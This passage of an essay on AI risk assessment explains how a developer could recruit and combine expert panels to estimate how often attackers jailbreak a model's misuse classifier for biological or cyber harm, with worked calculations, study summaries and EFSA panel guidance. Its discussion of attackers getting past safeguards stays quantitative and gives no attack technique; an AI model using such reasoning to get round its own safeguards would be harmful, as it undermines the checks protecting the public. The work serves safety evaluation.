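The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work but gave the worst estimates, perhaps because they had forgotten how much beginners don't know. A company that asked only virologists for the no-AI success rate could have got an estimate more than four times too high.

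However, nearly all of the superforecasters' advantage was in predicting the overall level. Uplift depends on the difference between the two rates, and the gap between the median forecasts was 8 points for superforecasters and 10 for virologists. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but the trial found no significant difference between the rates. This result favours superforecasters when a company needs a believable baseline, but both groups overestimated the added effect of AI by similar amounts.

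One trial is limited evidence. Of its 153 participants, only about five people in one group (6.6%) and four in the other (5.2%) succeeded. The differences in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists were also not statistically significant, although the three groups kept the same order more than three quarters of the time when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts.

Individuals within each group also varied a great deal. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who did best across 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. Those five biosecurity experts did better than 20 of the 30 superforecasters, so a company that chose only by category would have missed some of the best people.

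### Red teamers

Red teamers see whether a safeguard holds, how long each attempt takes and which defence stopped it, and they can try again within hours. This feedback helps them learn, so a red teamer who has tested several versions of a classifier can probably estimate well how much effort it will take to break the next one.

Red teamers get feedback only on their own attempts against the current safeguards. They don't learn whether a novice would have thought of the same approach, or whether a real attacker would have given up after the first ban. They usually don't learn whether the answers they extracted would have been useful in a laboratory either. Their practice may even mislead them on such questions. Rae and Alexander cite an argument that experts who go beyond their field can do worse than others, because they keep relying on the kind of evidence they know. A red teamer who normally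 gets through in two days could easily assume that real attackers need two days too.

Predicting whether a safeguard will still hold in three months is a different task, because it depends on what other people invent. The two biorisk surveys compared biologists, biosecurity experts and generalists. They did not test red teamers or safeguard engineers as separate groups, so their results can't show who is better at predicting when a safeguard will fail.

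A company could collect that evidence itself at little cost. At the start of each month, it could ask red teamers and engineers for the chance that the safeguard will get through the month without a serious new jailbreak. Suppose that it does so in 8 months out of 12. An engineer said 90% every month and a red teamer said 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, counts what happened as 1 or 0 and averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

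$$\text{engineer: } \frac{8(0.1)^2 + 4(0.9)^2}{12} \approx 0.28, \qquad \text{red teamer: } \frac{8(0.3)^2 + 4(0.7)^2}{12} \approx 0.22.$$

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every month would score 0.25, which is better than the engineer did. Twelve forecasts are too few to show much about either person's skill. Weekly questions, or questions about several safeguards at once, would provide more evidence sooner.

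### Safeguard engineers

Engineers have the private information on Rae and Alexander's list because they work with the company records described earlier. They also understand parts of the system well enough to explain why it failed. An engineer can often work out, or simply test, whether a change to the classifier will block an attack already in the logs.

Engineers are less reliable at predicting what attackers will do next. Rae and Alexander make a similar distinction with climate change. Scientists can calculate how a given rate of emissions will affect temperature, but predicting how governments will respond is a very different task. An engineer's knowledge of the classifier is more like the temperature calculation, while forecasting next year's jailbreaks is more like predicting what governments will do.

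Engineers also see more of the classifier's successes than its failures. The log shows a blocked request at once, but one that gets through may look like any other conversation, and nobody at the company may ever notice it. Suppose, as in the running example, that people make 1,000 attempts in a year and get the help they need in 250 of them. The classifier blocks the other 750, and the company later discovers 50 of the 250 that got through. Its records now contain 800 attempts, of which 50, or 6.25%, got through. An engineer who used that figure as the access share would estimate the residual uplift at 3.75 successful attacks a year, when it is really 15. With a threshold of 10, the company would release the model by mistake.

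A good engineer knows that some attacks go unnoticed, but still has to guess how many. Red teamers can help because they know about every attempt they make. Suppose they get past the safeguards 40 times without telling the monitoring staff in advance, and the staff notice 8. The company is then noticing about one in five of the attacks it fails to block, so if it knows of 50 real attacks that got through, it can estimate the total at 250. This estimate works only if real attackers are about as easy to notice as red teamers, and patient attackers may well be harder to notice.

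All this applies to an engineer with no stake in the answer. A later section covers how working for the developer might change an engineer's estimate.

### Generalist forecasters

Generalist forecasters don't observe the safeguard directly and may have no laboratory experience. The case for including them is that their probabilities have been reliable on many questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a regular survey on AI, counts people as superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, or if they were highly accurate on a public site for geopolitical forecasts.

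Superforecasters' skill may not transfer to other subjects. Rae and Alexander point out that the original tournament dealt mainly with newsworthy events, especially in politics, so its best performers may have known more about current affairs. The laboratory trial is some evidence against this, since superforecasters did at least as well as specialists on a question about cell culture and cloning. But we can't tell from one trial whether they understood why novices fail or just tend to expect low numbers.

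A larger tournament gives some reason to suspect the tendency. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Overall, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. On AI progress, the superforecasters did worse. The institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

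| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised than the domain experts. On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group expected, and superforecasters were again closer.

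In each of these cases, superforecasters expected less change than specialists did, which made them more accurate where change was slow and less accurate where it was fast. Expecting little change is often sensible. In the same tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue. But assuming little change is a poor way to estimate what next year's model will be able to do. A company might reasonably give generalists more say over the number of cybercrime attempts, which can be projected from past figures, than over the success rate of attempts that use a newly released AI model.

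Generalists also depend heavily on the material they're given. Rae and Alexander warn that even specialists give too much weight to whatever a briefing describes in most detail. A generalist who reads ten pages on the classifier and one paragraph on identity checks would probably think mostly about the classifier. Letting people look for their own information reduces the problem, but much of what matters about safeguards isn't public. In biology, secrecy also limits what people can tell each other. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of the 2022 tournament moved questions about catastrophic pathogens from its main part to separate surveys, where participants gave no reasons for their answers, because written arguments might have produced dangerous information. A generalist who can't read the specialists' reasons loses much of the benefit of being on a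 panel with them.

Specialists and generalists tend to agree more once they see evidence. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed 65 of the original 77 participants the trial results and each other's forecasts, then asked them again about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates covered a much narrower range. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but the agreement may partly come from people copying each other, and no outcome yet shows that the new figure is better.

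We also can't use the forecasts of the trial to decide whose views on catastrophe to trust. The 15 most accurate participants had initially given a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, against 0.3% for the whole group, a small gap given how widely individuals disagreed. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views on long-term risks.

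*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a recent wave of the institute's regular survey, which should produce more scores. It asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict near-term results on a benchmark that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Scores on such questions would help a company decide whom to ask about AI capabilities. They would help much less in deciding whom to ask how many people will attempt a biological attack, a question on which neither specialists nor superforecasters have shown that they are more accurate. Halving the number of attempts would bring the running example below its threshold, so if the two groups disagree by that much, the company would do better to report both figures than to pick the group with the better record on other questions.

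## Dividing the questions when nobody knows the whole chain

Once a company has matched each number to a kind of expert, it has to decide who answers which question. It can put every question to every member of one panel, give each number to a separate group of specialists, or have specialists brief a mixed panel that then answers all the questions.

### One panel answers everything

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used a single panel for the December 2025 study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had joined similar studies, and nine took part. They all worked on one scenario, in which moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

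The scenario had ten risk factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at a given step and the damage. For each factor, the experts considered five hypothetical AI systems of increasing ability. SaferAI described each system by the hardest task it could solve on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. Each expert therefore made 50 sets of estimates per round. Each set had the four numbers that the IDEA protocol requires, for a total of 200, plus written reasons. Superforecasters ran an online discussion between the two rounds. This process takes weeks or months, and SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios and language models for the rest.

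SaferAI could have reduced each person's work by dividing the factors among several groups. Murray and colleagues, who set out the method, kept the same group throughout because experts can make many of the estimates better once they have estimated other parts of the same model. For example, someone who has just worked out how hard it is to get into a company's network has a better idea of how many gangs could do it.

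A single panel also lets the analyst keep each person's answers together. Suppose one expert expects 2,000 clumsy attempts a year with an unguarded model, of which 5% succeed, and another expects 500 skilled attempts, of which 20% succeed. Both expect 100 successful attacks. But if the analyst averages the attempts and the success rates separately, the result is 1,250 attempts at 12.5%, or about 156 successes, which neither expert believes. SaferAI avoided this problem by simulating the scenario many times and taking all the factors in each run from one randomly chosen expert. This method requires every expert to answer every question.

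The drawback is that people have to answer questions they know little about. Suppose a red teamer with good evidence estimates the access share at 0.15, while eight biologists on the same panel guess 0.5. The average is about 0.46, which makes the estimated residual uplift 28 extra successful attacks a year instead of 9. A company with a threshold of 10 would then hold back a model it could have released. If the biologists had guessed too low, the company might have released a model it should have held back.

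Experts who are guessing ought to give wide ranges, so that the analyst can see they are unsure. SaferAI tested this indirectly by measuring, for each of nine experts, whether their ranges were wider where their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The low correlations suggest that some experts gave narrow ranges even where most of their colleagues disagreed with them. Those experts may still have been right, since the whole group can be wrong.

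A long questionnaire probably leads to careless answers too. The expert mentioned earlier, whose estimate was only a third of the baseline, was filling in one of 50 sets. Another expert gave the same answer for all five AI systems on one factor. The expert may have concluded that better AI makes no difference to that step, or may have had nothing to say about it.

All nine experts came from the same field, but they still disagreed widely about quantities, and they disagreed more when the hypothetical AI system was more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, and the system's ability made little difference to that disagreement. Members of a panel of virologists, red teamers and epidemiologists would have to answer many more questions outside their own fields, so this design would probably be harder to use for a biological risk than it was for SaferAI.

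The study is a useful example of how to run a panel, but it doesn't estimate how well a safeguard works. The experts assumed that attackers had full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they had got around its safeguards or because they were using a modified model whose weights are public. SaferAI notes that the method could include a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access, but left it out because recent reports suggested that determined attackers could already get past the safeguards of leading models. In the running example, this factor is the access share, and leaving it out sets it to 1. The residual uplift would then be the full 60 attacks a year, however good the company's classifier was.

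### Each number goes to its own specialists

If separate groups estimate separate numbers, people answer only the questions they know something about. The company may also find it easier to recruit experts. An epidemiologist who wouldn't spend a month on a study of AI safeguards might spend an afternoon estimating how far an outbreak would spread.

The company needs more people in total, though. For five groups of at least four experts each, it has to find at least 20 people, more than twice as many as SaferAI got from 43 invitations. It also has to run five discussions instead of one.

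A more serious problem is that the groups may picture different attacks. In the earlier example, one expert imagined many clumsy attackers and another imagined a few skilled ones. If everyone estimating attempts thinks like the first expert and everyone estimating success rates thinks like the second, the groups will say 2,000 attempts and a 20% success rate. Multiplying the two gives 400 successful attacks a year, four times what either expert would predict. Each group gave a sensible answer for the attack it had in mind, so adding more members who think the same way wouldn't help.

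This happened in a small pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems, and split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. One group decided that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that could solve difficult hacking puzzles would help them a lot. The other decided that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, so the same system would help only a little. The first group's estimates were higher.

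Only seven people answered all the questions, so much of the split may be due to who happened to be in each group. But the researchers could see the disagreement because both groups had answered the same questions. If one group had estimated the chance of creating the malware and the other the chance of getting it into a company's network, the researchers would have multiplied the two answers without learning that the groups disagreed about how useful AI was.

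The number of attempts may rise with the success rates, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out of their model. The analysts who estimate attempts therefore need to know those rates first, so the company can't send out all the questions on the same day.

### Specialists brief a mixed panel

In the remaining design, specialists explain the evidence to a panel of people from several backgrounds, who then estimate all the numbers. A red teamer might present the test results, a biologist might describe where beginners go wrong, and an engineer might go through the company's records of banned users. The panel can discuss one attack from beginning to end, and the analyst can keep each member's answers together. The company can also use its engineers' knowledge without having them estimate how well their own safeguard works. A later section examines this arrangement.

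SaferAI's ransomware panel did a small part of this. The superforecasters who ran the discussion questioned the specialists about their reasons, but the specialists still made the estimates.

Good briefings take time to prepare and to read. For the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues used a language model to help write a summary of each of the five benchmark tasks, and one of the benchmark's creators checked the summaries. The experts had seven and a half minutes per task to read the summary and make a first estimate. The researchers list the short time for reading and discussion among the study's limitations. Those experts already worked on cybersecurity and AI, so a panel that includes people who have never seen a classifier would need much longer, and the specialists would have to be available to answer questions.

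The main danger is that the panel just repeats what the specialists tell it. Suppose a red teamer says about 15% of attackers would get through, and nine panel members then give answers between 12% and 18%. The company then has one person's opinion that looks like close agreement among nine experts. This is worse than having only the red teamer's estimate, because the narrow spread makes the number look more reliable than it is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* raises a similar worry about its own reviewers, who saw a finished set of no-AI estimates before commenting and may have stayed too close to them.

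Specialists can reduce this danger by presenting evidence, such as how many people tried to get past the classifier and how long they took, and keeping their own estimates private until the panel has finished its first round. If two red teamers disagree about what the evidence means, the panel should hear from both.

None of the SaferAI studies compared these designs, so the choice between them depends mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. A single panel seems reasonable when one field covers most of the causal chain, as cybersecurity does for ransomware. For a safeguard against biological misuse, a briefed panel is probably better, since few people know much about both laboratory work and classifiers. If the company can only get a few hours from each specialist, it may have to use separate groups and put more effort into making their answers fit together.

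### When one expert's answer feeds another's question

Whichever design the company uses, someone has to combine different experts' numbers in one calculation. The hand-off problem arises when an expert has estimated something slightly different from what the calculation requires.

Suppose a red teamer tests a weaker classifier than the one in the earlier examples and reports that 80% of single requests get through. But the analyst needs the access share, which is measured over whole attempts. If the analyst enters 80%, the residual uplift is $60 \times 0.8 = 48$ extra successful attacks a year.

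But an attacker may need answers to several requests. If an attack requires five of them, and each has a separate 80% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five answers is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The residual uplift is then about 20 attacks a year instead of 48. The red teamer's figure and the analyst's formula were both correct. The mistake was to apply a figure for single requests to whole attempts.

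The lower figure may also be wrong, because it assumes that the five requests are independent, meaning that getting one answer makes the attacker no more likely to get the next. Often that won't be true, because a jailbreak that works on one request may work on the other four. SaferAI's cyber study describes the same effect in attacks on computer networks, where a criminal who has found a way to move from one machine to another may be able to reuse it.

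The same 80% could therefore come from very different situations:

| What happens to the five requests | Share of attempts that get all five answers | Residual uplift (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of attackers have a jailbreak that always works; the rest get nothing | 0.80 | 48 |
| 60% have such a jailbreak; the rest get each answer half the time | 0.61 | 37 |
| Every request has a separate 80% chance | 0.33 | 20 |
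| The classifier always blocks the same one of the five | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the classifier lets through four of the five requests, which look harmless, and blocks the one that matters, so no attacker gets everything they need. Attackers might still benefit from the other four answers, which the panel would have to count as partial help. A company with a threshold of 10 could release the model in this case but not in the other three, and the red teamer's 80% doesn't show which case applies.

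Retries also raise the attacker's chances. If the 80% refers to first tries, and a blocked attacker can rephrase the request once with another 80% chance of success, then 96% of requests get through. Even if the five requests are independent, the attacker then gets all five answers about 82% of the time, and the residual uplift rises back to 49.

Participants in the malware pilot ran into this kind of ambiguity. They asked whether the AI system could solve a task once or consistently, and whether it needed one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions, and they discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

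The best solution is to directly measure the chance of getting all five answers. The red team could try for all five in each run of the test. If it succeeds in 60 runs out of 100, the analyst can start from 0.6 without assuming anything about whether the requests are independent. Clymer and colleagues similarly time how long a red teamer takes to work through a whole list of requests. Experts still have to judge how real attackers differ from red teamers.

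A less obvious problem can arise between the access share and the success rates. In the running example with the original classifier, a quarter of attempts get the help they need, and the residual uplift is 15. That calculation assumes that the attackers who get past the safeguards are typical of all attackers, but they may well be more skilled.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% with an unguarded model. The other 800 come from unskilled attackers, whose success rates are 2.5% and 5%. Overall, this still gives 40 successes without AI and 100 with it. Now suppose that all 200 skilled attackers get past the safeguards, but only 50 of the unskilled ones do. The access share is still a quarter. But the residual uplift is now

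$$200 \times (0.30 - 0.10) + 50 \times (0.05 - 0.025) \approx 41$$

extra successful attacks a year, nearly three times the original estimate. The safeguards have stopped mostly the people who would have failed anyway. Murray and colleagues suggest that when something like attacker skill affects several steps, the model can include it as a shared cause. The analyst would then need estimates for skilled and unskilled attackers separately, which adds to the experts' work.

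The cybersecurity experts in the malware pilot also started from another group's estimate. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated that the criminal group would succeed in creating malware 25% of the time without AI. One of the cybersecurity experts tried to infer from this figure what skills such attackers must already have. Others asked how well defended the target was, how good the criminals were at using AI, and how long they had to finish the job. They needed those details to judge how much AI would change the success rate, but the forecasters' figure didn't include them.

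### Writing questions that fit together

To prevent these mistakes, the company should write each question so that it starts from exactly the situation in which the previous one ended. For the running example, three of the questions might be:

1. Of 1,000 people who set out to attack next year with help from this model, how many will get usable answers to all five requests on the attached list, counting repeated tries and new accounts?
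2. Of 1,000 people who have got those five answers past the safeguards, how many will go on to cause damage?
3. Of the same 1,000 people as in question 2, how many would have caused damage if the model had not existed?

In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, the correct answers would be 250, 250 and 85. The calculation then becomes $250 \times (0.25 - 0.085)$, which again gives about 41. The usual success rates of 10% and 4% would be wrong because they describe everyone who tries, while questions 2 and 3 are only about people who got through.

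The malware pilot separated two of these issues. It treated the chance of creating malware with AI as the chance of getting access to the AI system's abilities multiplied by the chance of succeeding with that access. The researchers told participants to estimate only the second. A company judging a safeguard needs both estimates and should make clear which one each question is about.

For its ransomware study, SaferAI asked experts to estimate the chance that an attacker would complete each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. This works as long as completing a step implies having completed all the earlier ones. An expert could easily miss that implication, so it is safer to state everything the attacker has already done, even if the questions become repetitive.

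The company should also name a person to check each place where one answer feeds into another question. The expert who answered the first question should read the second, and the expert who will answer the second should read the first. A red teamer can confirm that "those five answers" are the same ones that the test counted. A biologist might point out that a beginner would need fifteen answers, not five, so the red team tested too short a list. Neither has to understand the whole causal chain to do this.

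The company could test whether the checkers are paying attention by adapting a method from Murray and colleagues, who gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve estimates, three of them false. The company would change the conditions of one question so that they no longer match the previous answer, and see whether anyone objects. It would have to correct the question before the panel answered it.

Experts should be free to decline a question, so that an epidemiologist who has no idea how many attackers would get past a classifier can leave the answer blank instead of guessing 50%. This won't remove every bad guess. In the studies of ecologists and other scientists, people's ratings of their own knowledge were a poor guide to their accuracy, so some experts will decline questions they could have answered well, and others will confidently answer questions they should have declined. If only one or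 two people are willing to estimate a number, the company needs to recruit more experts for it.

Blank answers also make it harder to keep each person's estimates together. One solution is to ask the epidemiologist, after the discussion, which colleague's answer they would rely on for any question they left blank. The analyst can then use that colleague's estimate to complete the epidemiologist's set, but shouldn't count it as another independent opinion.

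The company should therefore record who answered each question, who declined and who relied on someone else's answer. Suppose eight people estimated the success rates, but only two red teamers estimated the access share and six colleagues adopted their figures. Without that record, both numbers would seem to come from eight experts, although the release decision would depend on two people's opinions of the classifier.

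## Recruiting the panel and filling gaps in it

If only two people on a panel can estimate the access share, the company has to look for more. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) faces a similar problem when it needs a number that nobody has measured, such as how fast a new contaminant spreads in imported food. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) explains how to build a panel for such cases. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024), a report on courses that EFSA commissioned, still refers to this guidance.

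### Writing a profile for each role

Before anyone suggests names, the organisers write a profile of the person the panel needs. EFSA considers knowledge of the subject essential but skill at expressing uncertainty as probabilities only desirable, because one or two hours of training can teach experts enough of that skill to take part.

In its worked example, the organisers want to know how contaminated with bacteria a consignment of imported food will be when it reaches the end user. They decide that experience of handling the food matters more than theoretical knowledge of the bacterium. They look for six people: an importer, a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector and two quality inspectors. The importer knows how the food travels but may never have measured contamination, and so can join the discussion as an adviser without giving estimates. In the same way, a biologist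 who has never seen a classifier could advise a safeguard panel.

EFSA also asks organisers to note where comparable experience would do. This is useful for AI safeguards, since few people have exactly the right background. For the running example, the profiles might look like this:

| Role | Essential experience | Comparable experience | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or terrorism analyst | Tracking attempts, or how long plots last, in the relevant field | Tracking fraud gangs or illegal arms sales | Commentary on AI and crime |
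| Biology specialist | Watching beginners do the laboratory work | Teaching related techniques | A senior post at a leading laboratory |
| Red teamer | Weeks spent trying to defeat safeguards on a released model | Testing fraud checks or spam filters | One famous jailbreak |
| Safeguard engineer | Handling logs and bans for a released model | Detecting abuse at another online service | Papers on classifiers |
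| Generalist forecaster | A scored record on many questions | Scored forecasts in one related field | Well-known predictions that nobody scored |

EFSA warns that someone with many years in a field may be less useful if most of those years came before a big change in it. An analyst who stopped tracking ransomware gangs before the gangs had language models may have little idea how many attempts to expect now, but could be a very good choice for estimating how often attacks succeed without AI.

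### Searching, screening and inviting

Organisers usually start with people they know. EFSA tells them to search databases, publications and organisation charts first, then ask the people they find to suggest others. Asking for suggestions, called snowballing, tends to stay inside one professional network, so EFSA allows it only as a supplement. EFSA also suggests asking for "counter-experts", people known to disagree with those already on the list.

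Literature searches miss people who don't publish. In the food example, the organisers write to importers and processing companies and ask each to suggest a suitable employee and other companies to contact. An AI company could write to red-teaming firms, incident responders, police cybercrime units and the safeguard teams of other developers.

EFSA screens candidates using their CVs and a 30-question form, which covers how often they make the relevant kind of judgement, whether they find out if they were right, and how long that takes. These answers are more useful than a job title, which EFSA lists among the unreliable signs of expertise, along with confidence, media presence and an employer's reputation. EFSA does accept that a famous name can help attract other experts.

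The invitation should explain the problem, what the expert will have to estimate, how long it will take and what it pays. It should also include questions about conflicts of interest and whether the expert's employer will give permission. For a face-to-face workshop, EFSA allows at least a full day to estimate a single number, though a practised group may get through four to six in two days. The ten numbers listed earlier for a safeguard would therefore take at least two workshops of that length.

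Many people will refuse, so EFSA has the organisers draw up a longlist and name substitutes in advance. SaferAI got about one acceptance for every five invitations. At that rate, a company that invites 20 red teamers will get four on average, but there is a 41% chance of getting fewer. To have a 90% chance of at least four, it would need to invite about 32, and there may not be 32 people who fit the profile. The company may then be tempted to give a red teamer's place to a biologist who happens to be free, which keeps the panel the same size but leaves one fewer person to estimate the access share.

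### Testing candidates with seed questions

The Classical Method, described earlier, weights experts using seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. EFSA says that this weighting seems to improve on a plain average when suitable seed questions exist, but that it depends on how closely they resemble the real questions. EFSA calls for at least ten seed questions in each discipline, and preferably more.

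Even ten questions give only a rough picture of an expert's calibration. If a company accepts anyone whose 80% ranges contain the right answer at least seven times out of ten, a well-calibrated expert has an 88% chance of passing, while an overconfident expert whose ranges contain the answer only half the time has a 17% chance. With five questions and a pass mark of four, the well-calibrated expert's chance falls to 74% and the overconfident expert's rises slightly to 19%. It therefore seems better to give people with poor scores more training than to exclude them.

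A panel covering biology, crime, red teaming and safeguard operations would need 40 questions, ten for each discipline. A company can probably write the ten for red teaming by asking how long its unpublished tests took. Its own engineers may have seen those results, so they would need questions about next month's tests. For crime, analysts could predict incident figures that are about to come out. But there is no set of past biological attacks from which to write ten questions about how many people attempt them, so a good score in biology would have to come from questions about something else.

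### When to stop recruiting

EFSA recommends the smallest panel that covers all the profiles. A face-to-face workshop works best with about six to ten people, while methods that limit discussion can include more.

Large panels help less than one might expect if their members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that all $n$ experts make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is $\rho$. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

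$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, six experts are worth 1.7 independent ones and 30 are worth 1.9. With a correlation of 0.1, six are worth 4 and 30 are worth 7.7. So a seventh member with different training and a different employer is likely to add more than a seventh who resembles the other six.

The company can reasonably stop searching when new enquiries keep producing names already on the list and it has found, for each number to be estimated, at least four willing people who fit the profile and don't all work for the same organisation. Four is a judgement, and the access share deserves more experts if the release decision depends on it. If the company can't find four for a number, it should report that gap along with the estimate.

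### What two large surveys counted as an expert

Large surveys of AI experts may not provide a ready-made list of candidates. The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted people as experts if they had substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions concerning harms from AI. To take part, they needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or policy think tank, or three substantive research contributions. Its organisers invited 826 people from a database and through referrals, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or outreach on professional networks. Participants judged for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate.

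Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, relied on reputation instead. They chose 303 people for their influential publications, leadership roles or participation in major AI conferences, and 76 responded. The researchers asked whether 27 measures, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs, would reduce four kinds of risk, which is closer to what a company needs to know. But the participants rated the measures for all four risks, whatever their field. Only about 12 of the 76 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so most opinions on how well filters would reduce those risks came from people in other fields.

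Neither survey was meant to find people who could judge a particular safeguard. Applied to four imaginary candidates, their criteria would probably work out like this:

| Candidate | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Uuk and colleagues | What the candidate could estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank researcher with two years in AI policy | Qualifies | Qualifies if well known | Possibly none of the numbers |
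| Virologist who trains beginners but has never worked on AI | Doesn't qualify | Doesn't qualify | Success without AI |
| Freelance red teamer who has published nothing | May not qualify | Unlikely to qualify | Evasion time |
| Engineer who runs a developer's classifier | Qualifies | Unlikely to qualify without publications | Patching speed, delay from a ban |

The surveys' results can't stand in for a panel's estimates either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked how much harm would remain after "pragmatic mitigations" in general, but not which mitigations would work. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required every measure, developers implemented it well and a capable regulator supervised them. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering would effectively reduce it. A company trying to judge its own filter needs to know whether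 the filter is well implemented, which participants were told to assume.

### Why qualified people are scarce

Murray and colleagues had trouble finding people who knew both AI and the relevant field of harm. A company can recruit people who know one and brief them on the other, but three more obstacles remain.

Some of the information that would help experts is hazardous. To estimate how many attackers would get answers to five requests about a pathogen, an expert would ideally see the requests. But the list shows which steps an attacker needs help with, so the company can't send it to everyone. If the company describes the requests only in general terms, one expert may imagine textbook questions and another a request for an unpublished technique. A reasonable compromise is to let two or three vetted specialists read the list and check that the general description conveys how difficult the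 requests are. The other experts may still lack details they want, but this check should prevent the worst misunderstandings.

Confidentiality agreements can also limit what experts tell the panel. A former safeguard engineer may remember which attacks got through and no longer depends on the company for a salary. If an agreement prevents the engineer from describing those attacks, the panel may get an estimate without the reasons behind it and have little to discuss. The company could waive the agreement in writing for the panel's work. It should also waive any non-disparagement clause, since otherwise the engineer might be free to describe the classifier but not to say that it works badly. Uuk and colleagues asked about several measures, including a whistleblower policy that avoids such restrictive agreements. For each of the four risks, between 66% and 75% of participants agreed that this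 policy would help.

The last obstacle is the workload, which organisers can reduce. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI didn't ask experts about any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could add little there. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* started each new round with participants' earlier answers filled in, so they only had to edit the ones they wanted to change. Even so, 58 of its 272 participants didn't complete all three rounds.

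### How convenience narrows opinion

When qualified people are scarce, organisers tend to accept whoever is easy to reach and willing to help. The resulting panel is a convenience sample, a term SaferAI uses for its own nine experts.

Suppose half of all qualified red teamers think attackers give up quickly and put the access share at 0.1, while the other half think attackers persist and put it at 0.4. A balanced panel would average 0.25, which gives the running example's residual uplift of 15 successful attacks a year. But suppose the organiser once worked with several people from the first group, and they recommend their colleagues. The panel might then have eight members who say 0.1 and one who says 0.4, which gives an average of about 0.13 and a residual uplift of 8. That is below the company's threshold of 10, so it can release the model. The panel also appears to agree closely, so nobody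 has an obvious reason to question the result.

A careful invitation list doesn't fully solve this, because some groups refuse more often than others. People in industry made up 17.2% of those Uuk and colleagues approached but only 7.9% of those who answered. About 6 of 52 people from industry took part, compared with 30 of 103 from non-profit organisations. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the people who answered may be more worried about AI than those who didn't. The 2026 survey's organisers have the same concern about people who nominate themselves. A panel that a company recruits through its business contacts could easily have the opposite bias.

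The company can check for this by asking everyone who refuses for one quick estimate, such as the access share, without reasons or a range. If the people who refused say 0.4 and those who accepted say 0.1, the company knows it has a problem, even if it can't persuade anyone who refused to join.

### Language models as stand-ins

A three-round study with a human panel usually takes three to four months, and the specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A language model can answer the same questions almost immediately, so organizers may be tempted to use one for any profile they haven't filled.

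SaferAI used a language model to simulate experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which needed thousands of estimates. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each describing a cybersecurity expert with a particular background. The model broke the task into steps, made a first estimate, assessed its uncertainty and gave a final answer. One human expert looked through the results for implausible figures.

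For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI could compare these answers with its human panel's. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The five personas' answers also varied less than the human experts' did. In some cases the model's estimates implied that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a weaker one, although the model had been told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

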